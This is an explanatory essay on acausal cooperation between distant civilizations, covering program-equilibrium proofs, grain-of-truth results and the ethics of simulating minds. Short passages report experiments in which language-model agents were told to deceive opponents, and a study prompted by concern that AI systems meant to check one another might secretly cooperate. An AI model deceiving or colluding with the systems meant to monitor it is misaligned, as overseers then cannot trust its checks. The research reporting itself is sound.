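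This comparison leaves out the work of finding the argument. A brute-force search through possible proofs could take far longer than the simulations. Critch's claim is more plausible for reasoners who can find short proofs by insight, as mathematicians do.

A commenter on Critch's essay objects that arguments of this kind apply only to agents we can prove things about. The commenter thinks there are fairly few of these, because their decisions must already be linked to ours. Simulations could create such a link with other agents by letting each side respond to what the other does. For example, nobody can prove from general principles that a particular person will return a favor, but an accurate simulation of that person might show it. The commenter also raises a possible reply, that we can hardly simulate agents we can't prove anything about.

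Proof and simulation overlap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. A written argument saves work only if it can skip most of the simulation's steps. Payor's argument can skip them because the programs follow a simple rule, but a civilization's decisions may depend on a long and complicated history.

We can prove that agents following the rule would cooperate with us, but we also need other evidence that such agents exist and are common among distant civilizations. If we thought 5% of civilizations followed the rule, we could use the proof to predict how that 5% would behave. Critch's method avoids the endless regress, but we would still need to study what civilizations are like, and that might involve simulations.

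### Language models that read each other's code

People sometimes write very simple programs for games of this kind. In Filan's podcast, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs only checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do better. They gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It did about as well when the researchers hid the names of the strategies (88.0%), and slightly worse when they replaced almost every name in the code with a random string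 (84.2%). The models were less accurate when a program made random choices.

These results suggest that o4-mini followed the logic of the code and didn't depend on familiar names. But the task was much easier than acausal trade. The opponent always made the same move, so the models didn't have to predict a program that was trying to predict them.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs and could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

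The researchers also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could be stable. In a game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximized their payoffs replaced both kinds.

The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first of the ten games. After that, the agents relied more on what they had seen their opponents do. Distant civilizations have no record of earlier games to learn from, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether such civilizations could cooperate.

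### Knowing only part of the program

Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They worried that AI systems meant to check on one another might secretly cooperate instead. They used eight programs and gave each one a set of probabilities for which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

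When programs required 80% confidence and learned from their opponents' behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome if this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they were facing. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed to remove only 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed complete information.

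These figures assume that proofs of failed searches never fit within the length limit. If these proofs do fit, full cooperation is still possible when programs have a lot of information about each other, but there is no single threshold.

One of the paper's theorems applies more directly to distant civilizations. It assumes that each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player learns about it. If neither player randomizes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. This supports the earlier point that a civilization can get away with defecting if its partner knows only what civilizations of its kind are usually like.

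### Beliefs that allow for the truth

Civilizations have only probabilistic beliefs about each other, not the certainty that proofs provide. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories where a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Payor's lemma might still work in those theories. If it does, programs that are uncertain about each other could cooperate in much the same way as programs that use proofs. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference article updated in May 2026, still describes this as only a possibility.

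Probabilistic reasoners also have a more basic problem, which is that each can rule out what the other actually does. Suppose two friends want to meet every day, at either a café or a park, but can't talk to each other. Each believes that the other goes to the same place every day, and gives even odds to the two places. On the first day, one goes to the café and the other to the park. On the second day, each goes where the other was, so they miss each other again. Each has now done something to which the other gave zero probability.

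They failed because neither had considered that the other might be adapting too. For a player to learn what the other is doing, its initial beliefs must give some probability to the other's actual strategy. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to any beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player is using.

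Adding more strategies to the set isn't enough. Suppose each player considers every strategy that a computer program could carry out. The best response may then be a strategy that no program can carry out. If both players use such a response, each has again ruled out the strategy the other is using.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, introduced the idea with two other researchers in 2015.

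An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same question would lead to a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the opposite, which would make either answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random, returning 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The program then outputs each number half the time, so neither is more likely and neither answer is wrong.

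With such an oracle, each player can ask what the others will do, even while the others ask the same about that player. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. They prove that players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium if they play a known game repeatedly. They have a similar result for players who don't know which game they are playing, but these players must sometimes pick a possibility they consider likely and act as if it were true.

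The paper also shows that its strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that gets as close as we like to the right answer, though we may not be able to tell how close the current guess is. For example, to predict whether a computation will ever finish, we could guess "no" while it is running and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But if the computation is still running after a billion years, we can't tell whether "no" is the final answer.

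A civilization that used this method to predict another would have the same difficulty. It might use all the computing power in its region and still not know whether its prediction was any good. The result shows that the players' beliefs can be consistent, but it doesn't provide a practical way to calculate them.

Distant civilizations would also need to use the same oracle. In the example of the two friends, both could consistently expect to meet at the café, or both could consistently expect to meet at the park. If each consulted a different oracle, they could still miss each other. Civilizations that never observe each other also can't correct their beliefs through repeated play.

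### Agents that predict themselves

Even players who predicted each other perfectly might not cooperate, since the only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can do better because they predict their own actions along with everything else. They can then learn that similar agents tend to act alike, and treat their own choices as evidence about what others will choose. Such an agent cooperates with its twin without seeing the twin's source code.

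Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'. This equilibrium builds on Spohn's dependency equilibrium. But the agents' priors must also contain a grain of truth. The most general version considers every computable universe and relies on reflective oracles, so it is no more practical than the methods of Wyeth and colleagues.

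The general version also gives a reason to expect some correlation between agents. It assigns more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe is easier to describe if its inhabitants are alike. Suppose that, after describing one agent, we need 3 more bits to say "and another just like it" but 20 to describe a particular different agent. If each extra bit halves the weight, the universe with the copy gets 1/8 of the original weight, and the one with the different agent gets about a millionth.

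But there are many possible different agents, so together they may still outweigh the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent starting from these weights will expect its behavior to carry some information about the rest of the world, but how much depends on the case. Agents with the most similar programs may also have the same values, so this result doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection that we may correlate mainly with agents who already want what we want.

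## When would a model of a civilization contain minds?

To study its possible partners, a civilization could simulate their histories, write equations for how their values change, or prove theorems about how they make decisions. If some of this work creates conscious beings, the civilization might make them suffer, and might end their existence whenever it finishes a calculation. According to Arbital, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested calling this kind of moral harm "mind crime."

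Being conscious means having experiences. A commenter on that article complains that it treats "sentient" and "sapient" as synonyms, although "sapient" means intelligent. If intelligence alone gave a being moral standing, building any advanced AI would be a mind crime.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a full simulation of a person would be conscious, that a much coarser model might be conscious, and that a proof or statistical summary might be. The difference matters because ECL mostly requires rough models.

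### Would a full simulation be conscious?

Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can simulate its own history in detail, civilizations that can run many such simulations almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument assumes that simulated people can be conscious. If they couldn't, our own experiences would prove that we weren't simulated. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that advanced civilizations would avoid running these simulations. It accepts that simulated people can be conscious but adds that we may have no way to find out whether they are.

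The assumption that a simulation could contain minds usually rests on computational functionalism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines this as the view that computational organization determines consciousness. On this view, a computer that carried out the right computation could be conscious, whatever it was made of. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the argument for simulated minds also requires that a computer can calculate what the brain does, that the calculation is feasible on a machine someone could build, and that the simulation preserves whatever organization the mind depends on. A mature civilization's huge computers would help only with feasibility.

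The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated brain wouldn't think or feel, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really does add. A hurricane consists of wind and water, which the simulation leaves out, but addition depends only on the steps of the calculation. Searle's example therefore doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like a hurricane or more like addition.

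In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a simulation would have to preserve. They use a toy system with two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y takes the old value of x if the input is 0 and the opposite of that value if the input is 1. The system outputs x.

Suppose x starts at 0, y starts at 1, and the input is always 0. The output is then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A computer that stores x and y and updates them by the same rule gives the same output, and so does a recording. But if we change y to 0 at the start, the computer outputs only zeros, as the original system would, while the recording still plays 0, 1, 0, 1. A table listing the right output for every possible series of inputs would handle other inputs correctly, which the recording can't, but it would have no y to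 change.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of internal cause and effect, then anything that reproduces those causal relations will be conscious in the same way, even if we call it a simulation. They don't claim that every brain simulation would reproduce them, or that any existing computer does.

### Theories that make the hardware matter

Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a physical system affects itself as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of this influence that splitting the system into parts would remove. Findlay and others (2024), as described by Chandaria and colleagues, compared a network of four units with a 117-unit computer that simulates it perfectly. The network's Φ is about 391 and the computer's is below 6, although both give the same output. If IIT is right, a conventional computer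 running a perfect simulation of a brain would have little or no consciousness.

Kanai and Ma reply that IIT measures the computer's physical components, but the simulated system may have its own units, each made up of many components. IIT also assumes that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without this assumption, the simulation might be conscious at its own, coarser level. They don't claim to have shown that the assumption is false. Even if the assumption is true, a computer with a more brainlike physical structure could have a high Φ.

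Biological theories give other reasons for doubt. Searle compared consciousness to digestion, which requires real acids and enzymes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things like heart rate and blood sugar, and that feelings are how we perceive the body's condition. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Milinkovic and Aru (2026) argue that the brain's computation can't be separated from its physical workings, because processes at every scale, from ion channels to the whole brain, constantly affect one another.

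A computational functionalist would say that these features reflect how our consciousness happened to evolve, and that other minds might not need them. Kanai and Ma ask critics to identify exactly what the biology contributes and why a computer couldn't do the same. Many biological theories leave room for artificial minds of some kind. Milinkovic and Aru, for example, think a nonliving system could be conscious if it computed the way brains do.

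### Coarser models

If consciousness depends on some kind of organization, a model can leave out any detail below the level where that organization appears. Chandaria and colleagues use the term "critical level" for the coarsest description that still includes everything relevant to consciousness. Suppose the pattern of signals between neurons matters, but the chemistry inside each neuron doesn't. A simulation could then replace each neuron with a simple formula and still be conscious. If it replaced all the neurons in a brain region with their average activity, it might not be conscious.

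Some theories imply that a model could be conscious without simulating individual neurons. According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and the winning process's information becomes conscious when it reaches all the others. A model of a diplomat might contain no neurons but keep track of her competing worries, which one she was attending to, and how it affected her memory, plans and speech. That might be enough of a workspace for the model to be conscious. However, some philosophers think the theory explains only which information a mind can use, not why it has experiences.

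Arbital's argument that efficient models might be conscious goes further, because it applies even to models that don't describe any exact person. Such a model might leave some parts of a mind abstract and compute the rest in detail. Suppose a civilization doesn't know whether an alien leader grew up rich or poor. Its model might represent her childhood only as a 60% chance that she was rich, then work through her fears, her self-image and her reasons for each decision. A real leader would have had a definite childhood, but the parts of the model computed in detail might still be conscious, just as you would still be conscious if you forgot your childhood.

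According to Arbital, the moral problem arises if the model is a person, even if it differs from the person it was meant to predict. A civilization therefore couldn't avoid mind crime by making its models inaccurate.

A model made of probabilities and abstractions may still have experiences, because its abstract elements are working parts of the computation. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that such a model can't be conscious. He adds that a model that accurately predicted what he would say about consciousness would claim to be conscious for much the same reason that he does.

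Whether a model of a civilization contains minds depends on how it makes its predictions. Chandaria and colleagues note that language models learn to reproduce human conversation, so they may talk like conscious beings whether or not they are conscious. A predictor of aliens could likewise learn patterns in what they say without reproducing the thinking behind them. But it would need examples to learn from, and we have none from civilizations beyond the cosmological horizon. Anyone predicting an unfamiliar mind might have to work out its thinking step by step, which is more likely to create a mind within the model.

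Kanai and Ma's theory doesn't clearly settle whether these mixed models are conscious. They show that if small differences in organization make only small differences to consciousness, then a model whose organization is close enough to a person's will be conscious in nearly the same way as that person. But the organization of a model that averages over many possible people may not be close to any of theirs, in which case the result doesn't support either conclusion.

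### From equations to emulated people

The simplest model of a civilization might be an equation for how its values change. For example, it might use the level of wealth and the share of people who put happiness first this century to calculate that share for the next century. A few numbers would represent billions of people. No part of the calculation would correspond to anyone's thinking, so even a computational functionalist would have no reason to expect it to contain a mind.

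An agent-based model represents individuals separately. Each simulated person might have an opinion, some wealth and a list of neighbors, and at every step shift their opinion slightly toward the neighbors' average. These agents are barely more complicated than thermostats, which have essentially no chance of being conscious according to Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative calculations.

But simple parts can add up to a complicated whole. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China each playing the part of a neuron, so that together they worked like a brain. He doubted that the whole nation would be conscious, while Kanai and Ma say that the idea's strangeness alone is no reason to reject it. A model of how opinions spread isn't wired like a brain, so it is unlikely to become conscious in this way by accident.

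To predict politics well, a modeler might give agents memories, goals, moods and beliefs about what others think of them, which would make it harder to judge whether the agents have minds. Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can have experiences. If it isn't, the agents might become conscious long before they resembled people.

At the other extreme, a civilization might emulate individuals neuron by neuron. If computational functionalism is true, these models are the most likely to be conscious. If IIT or a biological theory is true instead, even these models may not be conscious when run on a conventional computer, and a model's level of detail may make little difference.

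Simulating only a few decision-makers in detail and sketching everyone else would greatly reduce the number of likely minds, but it is hard to keep all the sketches simple. A president's decisions depend on conversations with advisers, rivals and family, so the model must produce convincing responses from them whenever she talks to them. If 100 leaders each have 50 close contacts and no two leaders share any, 5,000 more people need fairly detailed models at least some of the time. The modeler could replace some conversations with summaries of their outcomes if the exact words don't matter.

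According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, there is no obvious reason why anyone gathering intelligence would need simulations with conscious beings, since simulations that take less computation might work just as well. That is plausible for finding out how common a value is, but less so for predicting how a particular leader would respond to an unusual offer.

### Proofs and summaries

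A finished proof or statistic is much less likely to be conscious, because nothing is happening in it. If a civilization writes down that 60% of species like ours end up valuing knowledge, that statistic is no more conscious than a census report. Kanai and Ma say that a file describing every connection in a brain isn't conscious while it sits in storage.

Checking a proof is an activity, but it doesn't usually involve carrying out the detailed thinking of the agents the proof is about. Payor's six-line proof, for example, shows that certain agents will cooperate, but none of its steps reproduce their thoughts. The hardest case is a proof that lists every step of a simulated person's thinking. A checker reads each step and confirms that it follows from the one before. By Kanai and Ma's standard, this is more like playing a recording than like thinking, because if we changed one line, the checker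 would report an error and the later lines would stay the same.

Producing a proof or statistic might involve simulating minds, even though the result contains none. To find the 60% figure, the civilization might have rerun 10,000 histories containing billions of people in total. Someone might also have run a simulated person to discover the steps in the long proof.

### Tests for what is not a person

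A civilization could try to check its models before running them. Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that takes a program and returns either "don't know" or "definitely not a person". The test may return "don't know" for programs that aren't people, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson predicate* (2015) explains that such a test only requires knowing what consciousness isn't, which might be easier than knowing what it is.

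A useless test for ruling out that something is a person is easy to write. Yudkowsky's example is "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person." A useful test must also rule this out for programs that can predict people or civilizations, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no such test.

Arbital gives several reasons why it is hard to write a test that can show a program contains no minds. We would have to know something that every conscious program must have, and theories of consciousness disagree about what that is. Integrated information theory (IIT) suggests a simple test that clears every program on a conventional computer, but using it would be disastrous if computational functionalism were true. We also can't clear every program that seems to model something harmless, such as gravity, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer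 that runs a person.

A civilization that searches for accurate models also tends to select programs that contain a person but pass a test meant to exclude them. Suppose the test wrongly clears one in a million programs that contain a person. If the civilization tests a billion such programs, about 1,000 will pass. If programs that contain people predict people best, the civilization will probably choose one of those 1,000.

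Minds would be harder to recognize in models of aliens. Chandaria and colleagues note that theories of consciousness draw almost entirely on humans and other mammals, so we don't know which features are essential to consciousness and which are peculiar to us. If we tested for humanlike emotions or a humanlike sense of self, we might overlook a modeled alien who had neither but could still suffer.

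A test for whether a program is conscious might itself create minds. The obvious test, running the program and asking it, would create any mind the program contains before we got an answer. Bogdan Butnaru, commenting on Arbital's article, adds that a complicated analysis could accidentally contain people even if the program it examines doesn't. We would therefore need to test the test before using it, then test that second test, and so on.

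This regress stops if someone can show that a test is harmless whatever program it examines. For example, a rule might clear any model that uses less than a kilobyte of memory. Checking this takes very little computing and no understanding of minds. Some theories attribute a trace of consciousness to very simple systems, but hardly anyone would expect a model that small to contain a person. The rule would clear an equation for value change, which may be all that some forms of ECL require, but not any model that could predict an individual's response to a deal.

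A civilization can also reason about a program it never runs. When a reader made this point about *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important. The civilization can therefore consider the possibility that certain aliens exist, as long as it avoids some ways of thinking about them, though its abstract reasoning would need checking too.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on learning the difference

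Arbital's article describes how an AI might commit mind crime before it knew what to avoid. We might ask the AI to work out what we would say about consciousness if we could think about it for a thousand years, and the AI might answer by simulating us.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this in the comments. He asked Yudkowsky to consider the first AI that could predict reasonably well whether Yudkowsky would say a given computation might be mind crime. The AI would only have to approve most useful computations and flag all the dangerous ones. Christiano found it implausible that this AI would itself do serious moral harm.

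Yudkowsky thought a model of a civilization might contain minds. He thought the task would require nearly all the abilities of a fully aligned AI, and that an AI that learned to do it by brute force might easily simulate trillions of versions of him.

Christiano replied that the AI could apply its values to its own thinking. An AI with even a basic understanding of Yudkowsky could predict that he would object to a literal simulation of himself. The AI could also consider why it was running a computation, since a computation meant to predict a person is an obvious warning sign. In doubtful cases it could ask a human or avoid the computation, provided this wasn't too burdensome. As it became able to think in more dangerous ways, it would also get better at recognizing the danger.

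Yudkowsky answered that an approximate definition of a mind would fail to cover some cases, and that the best predictor of a mind would probably be one of them. That predictor might be an ordinary conscious program in a form the definition didn't recognize. To fix the definition, the AI would need to understand much better what people mean by consciousness, and it might not be able to learn that without simulating them. He asked Christiano which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, so that it never needed to create a mind to learn how to avoid creating one.

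Christiano is persuasive about the obvious cases. People often predict what a friend would find immoral without, as far as anyone knows, creating a second mind in their heads. Today's language models can explain what philosophers would say about a computation, and they learned this from text, not from detailed simulations of the philosophers. We can't be sure that language models have no experiences, but their abilities make it less likely that judging mind crime roughly would require trillions of detailed copies.

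Yudkowsky has the stronger case when an AI is searching for the most accurate possible model of a person. Verbal descriptions are easier to judge than unfamiliar programs, and a civilization studying distant partners would see Christiano's warning sign constantly, for safe and dangerous models alike, because its whole project is to predict minds. It could do without every doubtful model if it only wanted to know which values were common, but avoiding them all might rule out nearly every model that could help it make a deal with a particular partner.

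### When no theory is certain

A modeler that doesn't know which theory of consciousness is right can still estimate the chance that a model is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues do this with a weighted average. For each level of description, they estimate how likely the system is to be conscious if that level is the one that matters, then weight the estimate by how likely that level is to matter.

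For example, suppose a modeler gives a 50% chance to computational functionalism and a 50% chance to theories on which nothing in a conventional computer is conscious. With made-up figures for how likely each model is to preserve enough of a mind's organization, the results are:

| Kind of model | Chance of consciousness if computational functionalism is true | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated person | 95% | 47.5% |
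| Coarse model of a person's thinking | 20% | 10% |
| Simple agent with a few variables | 0.1% | 0.05% |

If a civilization ran a million coarse models of the same design, each with a 10% chance of being conscious, the expected number of minds would be 100,000. But the models are so alike that probably either all or none of them would be conscious. In that case, the civilization would face a 10% chance of having created a million minds and a 90% chance of having created none, and running more models wouldn't make the outcome more predictable.

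Such estimates depend heavily on which theories of consciousness one favors. In illustrative assessments of current language models, Chandaria and colleagues put the chance of consciousness anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and aren't a measured range. The table's ranking of models is more reliable than its percentages, because on most theories, leaving out more of a person's thinking doesn't make a model more likely to be conscious.

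A conscious model would not necessarily suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Chandaria and colleagues cite, argues that suffering also requires bad feelings, a sense that they are one's own, and an inability to recognize them as mere representations. If he is right, a civilization could prevent suffering by reliably leaving out any one of these. For example, it might let its simulated people know that their pain was only part of a model. But this knowledge would probably change their behavior, making them a poor guide to what the aliens they represent would do.

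## Does modeling a merely possible civilization bring its people into existence?

Suppose a civilization wants to know what a species called the Velans would value. It has no evidence that any Velans exist. It simulates 3,000 years of their history, records what they value in the final year, and deletes the simulation while ten billion of them are still alive in it. Assume the simulation is detailed enough for these people to be conscious.

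If the modeler created the Velans, it is responsible for a great deal of suffering. The modeler might reply that it only observed them, and that they would have lived these lives whether or not it ran the model. Whether this excuse works depends partly on what merely possible people are.

### Are there any merely possible people?

Actualists hold that there are no merely possible things. Most philosophers prefer this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate*. If actualism is right, there were no Velans before the run, and running the model created them.

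Actualists have trouble explaining what makes statements about possible people true. For example, Pope Francis had no children but could have had some. Yet it seems that nobody who exists could have been his child, because presumably nobody who exists could have had different parents. Possibilists say there are merely possible people, including some who could have been his children. Some philosophers add that these people exist just as fully as we do, but happen not to be part of the physical world.

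Possibilism does little to excuse the modeler. A merely possible child has no body and isn't conscious, though it could have had a body and been conscious. So even if there were merely possible Velans before the simulation started, none of them felt hunger or grief until then.

David Lewis held a more radical view, called modal realism. He thought that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way. Each is as real as ours, and no world can affect another. "Actual" means "in this world", much as "here" means "in this place". On this view, if Velans are possible, real Velans live in some other world.

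The Velans would also be real in Max Tegmark's multiverse, where every mathematical structure exists as a universe. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark doubts that a simulation needs to run for the universe it describes to be real. Time inside a simulated universe doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so the computer could store the whole history instead of calculating it step by step. A complete description of a universe like ours might fit on a memory stick. Tegmark thinks it would be absurd for that universe's reality to depend on whether the stick exists.

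Even if neither of these theories is true, the Velans would exist without the run in an infinite universe where every possible history happens somewhere. The run would then add at most another instance of their lives.

### If they suffer anyway, does the run matter?

Critics of modal realism argue that it would make morality pointless, because if you save a drowning child, someone just like you in another world lets a similar child drown, and vice versa. The modeler could likewise say that sparing the Velans would be pointless because another modeler would simulate them instead.

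Lewis replied that this is a problem only for people who want to maximize the total good across all worlds. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis thought our moral aims are "egocentric", in a broad sense that includes concern for our families, our country and our planet's other inhabitants. Evils in other worlds are irrelevant to these aims. The simulated Velans are in the modeler's own world, so Lewis's reply gives the modeler no excuse to ignore them. On Lewis's account, our world includes everything connected to us by space and time, so someone who accepted his reply could still care about civilizations beyond the cosmological horizon.

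Hill (2022) instead argues, in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, that your counterpart's choice is causally independent of yours, like the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Whatever your counterpart does, one more child survives if you save the one in front of you. A causal decision theorist should therefore save the child and, by the same reasoning, spare the Velans.

Most supporters of ECL can't give this answer, because they reject the causal reasoning behind it. They could say instead that other modelers probably reason as they do, so their own restraint is evidence of restraint elsewhere. That makes sense in an infinite universe, where we don't know how common such simulations are, but it doesn't help with Lewis's worlds, because he held that nothing we do can change the total good across all of them.

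### Does a second run add a second experience?

If the Velans exist elsewhere, the modeler needs to know whether another instance of a life adds anything. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers this question for two brains in exactly the same conscious state. Under the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same, while under Unification there is only one, which both brains produce.

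Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make the copy. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause pain, even by torture, and Bostrom thinks we should reject any view with that result.

He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly get a reading of 3.1 degrees. We can normally assume that we aren't among them, because such mistakes are rare. But if each exact experience counts only once, however many brains have it, the mistaken readings are as numerous as the correct ones.

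His third argument is that Unification makes your experience depend on brains in distant galaxies. Your brain might produce experience only from 10:32 to 10:34 tonight, while it was in states that had never occurred anywhere else. This seems less damaging than the other two arguments, because a supporter of Unification could say that your experience continues after 10:34 and that your brain then shares it with another brain.

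Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would end up at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

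A mailing-list response, *Re: Bostrom Paper*, calls Bostrom's argument from ethics "wishful thinking", since a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true. It suggests that our choices can still matter ethically even if every experience already occurs, because some histories are more common than others. This could also let us trust the temperature reading, since mistakes would still be rare. But if each run makes the Velans' history more common, and suffering is worse when it is more common, then a thousand runs are worse than one, much as Duplication implies.

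### A thousand runs

Suppose the modeler runs the Velans' history a thousand times on separate computers that all start in the same state and make no random choices. The runs will match exactly. If the modeler instead makes a small change in the year 2900 of each run, they will be identical for 2,900 years and different for the last 100. The two theses then give these totals, if we ignore any Velans elsewhere and assume that all experiences differ after the change:

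| What the modeler does | Years of history that count under Duplication | Under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same history 1,000 times | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Runs 1,000 histories separately, each changed in 2900 | 3,000,000 | 102,900 |
| Runs the shared 2,900 years once, then 1,000 different endings | 102,900 | 102,900 |

If Duplication is true, Tallinn's method of running shared history only once therefore reduces suffering as well as computation, because it avoids repeating 2,900 years of famines and wars 999 times. If Unification is true, the method makes no difference to how much the Velans suffer.

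Unification also makes very small differences important. Suppose a Velan is in agony in a room with blue walls. A thousand exact copies add nothing, but if the modeler gives the walls a thousand noticeably different shades of blue, there are a thousand agonies. It is hard to see why wall color should matter so much. A supporter of unification could count near-duplicates as only slightly more than one agony, but would then need a rule for how much each difference adds.

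In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) thinks it is partly a matter of opinion whether two brains are duplicates. Two programs can behave identically while running on different machines in different places. He expects that simulations by different civilizations would rarely match neuron for neuron, though many of the simulated people might still act alike.

A difficulty with Duplication is deciding how to count the runs. Bostrom imagines slicing a computer's wires lengthwise and inserting insulation until there are two computers. He argues that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because the two halves can then work independently. A machine that only doubles each basic component and recombines the signals after every step still produces one experience. So a modeler that used duplicate parts to catch errors might create one set of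 Velans, while one that ran two separate machines and compared the final results would create two.

Bostrom argues that the number of experiences can be a fraction. A computer with inherently unreliable parts, each giving the right output only 99% of the time, could by luck run exactly as a reliable machine would. If the parts were completely random, a lucky run would only mimic the calculation and wouldn't produce any experience. Bostrom sees no plausible point between reliable and completely random parts at which all the experience would suddenly disappear. He concludes that a lucky run on the unreliable computer might contain, for example, 0.85 of an experience. The Velans in it wouldn't notice anything, because the amount of experience would shrink without changing how it feels.

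### Weights and written numbers

One could avoid counting instances by saying that each matters only through its measure, the weight that also affects what a distant trading partner is worth. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark asks whether a universe exists "more" if someone also simulates it on a computer, but he doesn't settle the question. He mentions weighting structures by the length of their descriptions, but warns that the result depends on how one writes the description, and that no way of writing it is obviously right.

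Tomasik considers a similar proposal that would give people less weight the more information it takes to locate them. A biological human might be located as "the 10,481,284,089th human born" since a certain date on a certain planet. To locate a simulated person, we must also specify the computer and the simulation. If that takes 30 more bits, and each bit halves the weight, a simulated Velan counts for about a billionth as much as a similar biological one.

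Under this measure, a thousand repeated runs together count for roughly as much as a single run, because picking out one of them takes about 10 bits, which reduces its weight to about a thousandth. The same would be true of a thousand different histories, or of biological people. Picking out one person from eight billion takes about 33 bits, so a planet with that many people would count for about as much as a planet with one. That is a good reason not to use this measure for moral questions, whatever its merits in physics.

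A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests that minds in less detailed simulations have less "realityfluid", or weight. If so, the modeler could make the Velans' suffering less important by using a coarser model. But if the Velans were still conscious and felt the same pain, it is unclear why their pain should matter less.

Another commenter argues that even an exact simulation of you can be irrelevant to your decisions, just as writing down a large number that encoded your mind would be. This raises the question of whether the modeler would create the Velans by writing their entire history as one enormous number.

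*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) gives a good reason to think that modeling a civilization wouldn't bring its people into existence. The meaning of a string of digits depends on the language used to read it, and in a suitable language the string "0" describes every possible universe. If a description were enough to create people, anyone who wrote a zero would create the Velans and every other possible person.

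Tegmark can agree that the number creates nobody, because he thinks the people it describes exist without it. An actualist has to explain why running a program differs from writing the number down. The most promising answer is Kanai and Ma's point about internal cause and effect. In a running simulation, a Velan's fear can cause her to flee, while digits written on a page have no effect on each other.

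### Is it wrong to create people with bad lives?

Suppose the run does create the Velans. Their history is full of famine and war, but nearly all of them have lives worth living. The modeler could have simulated a gentler planet instead. Different couples would then have met and had different children, so none of the Velans who suffered through the famines would have lived. They can't complain that the modeler made them worse off. Yet if the gentler planet would have been just as informative, choosing the harsh one seems wrong.

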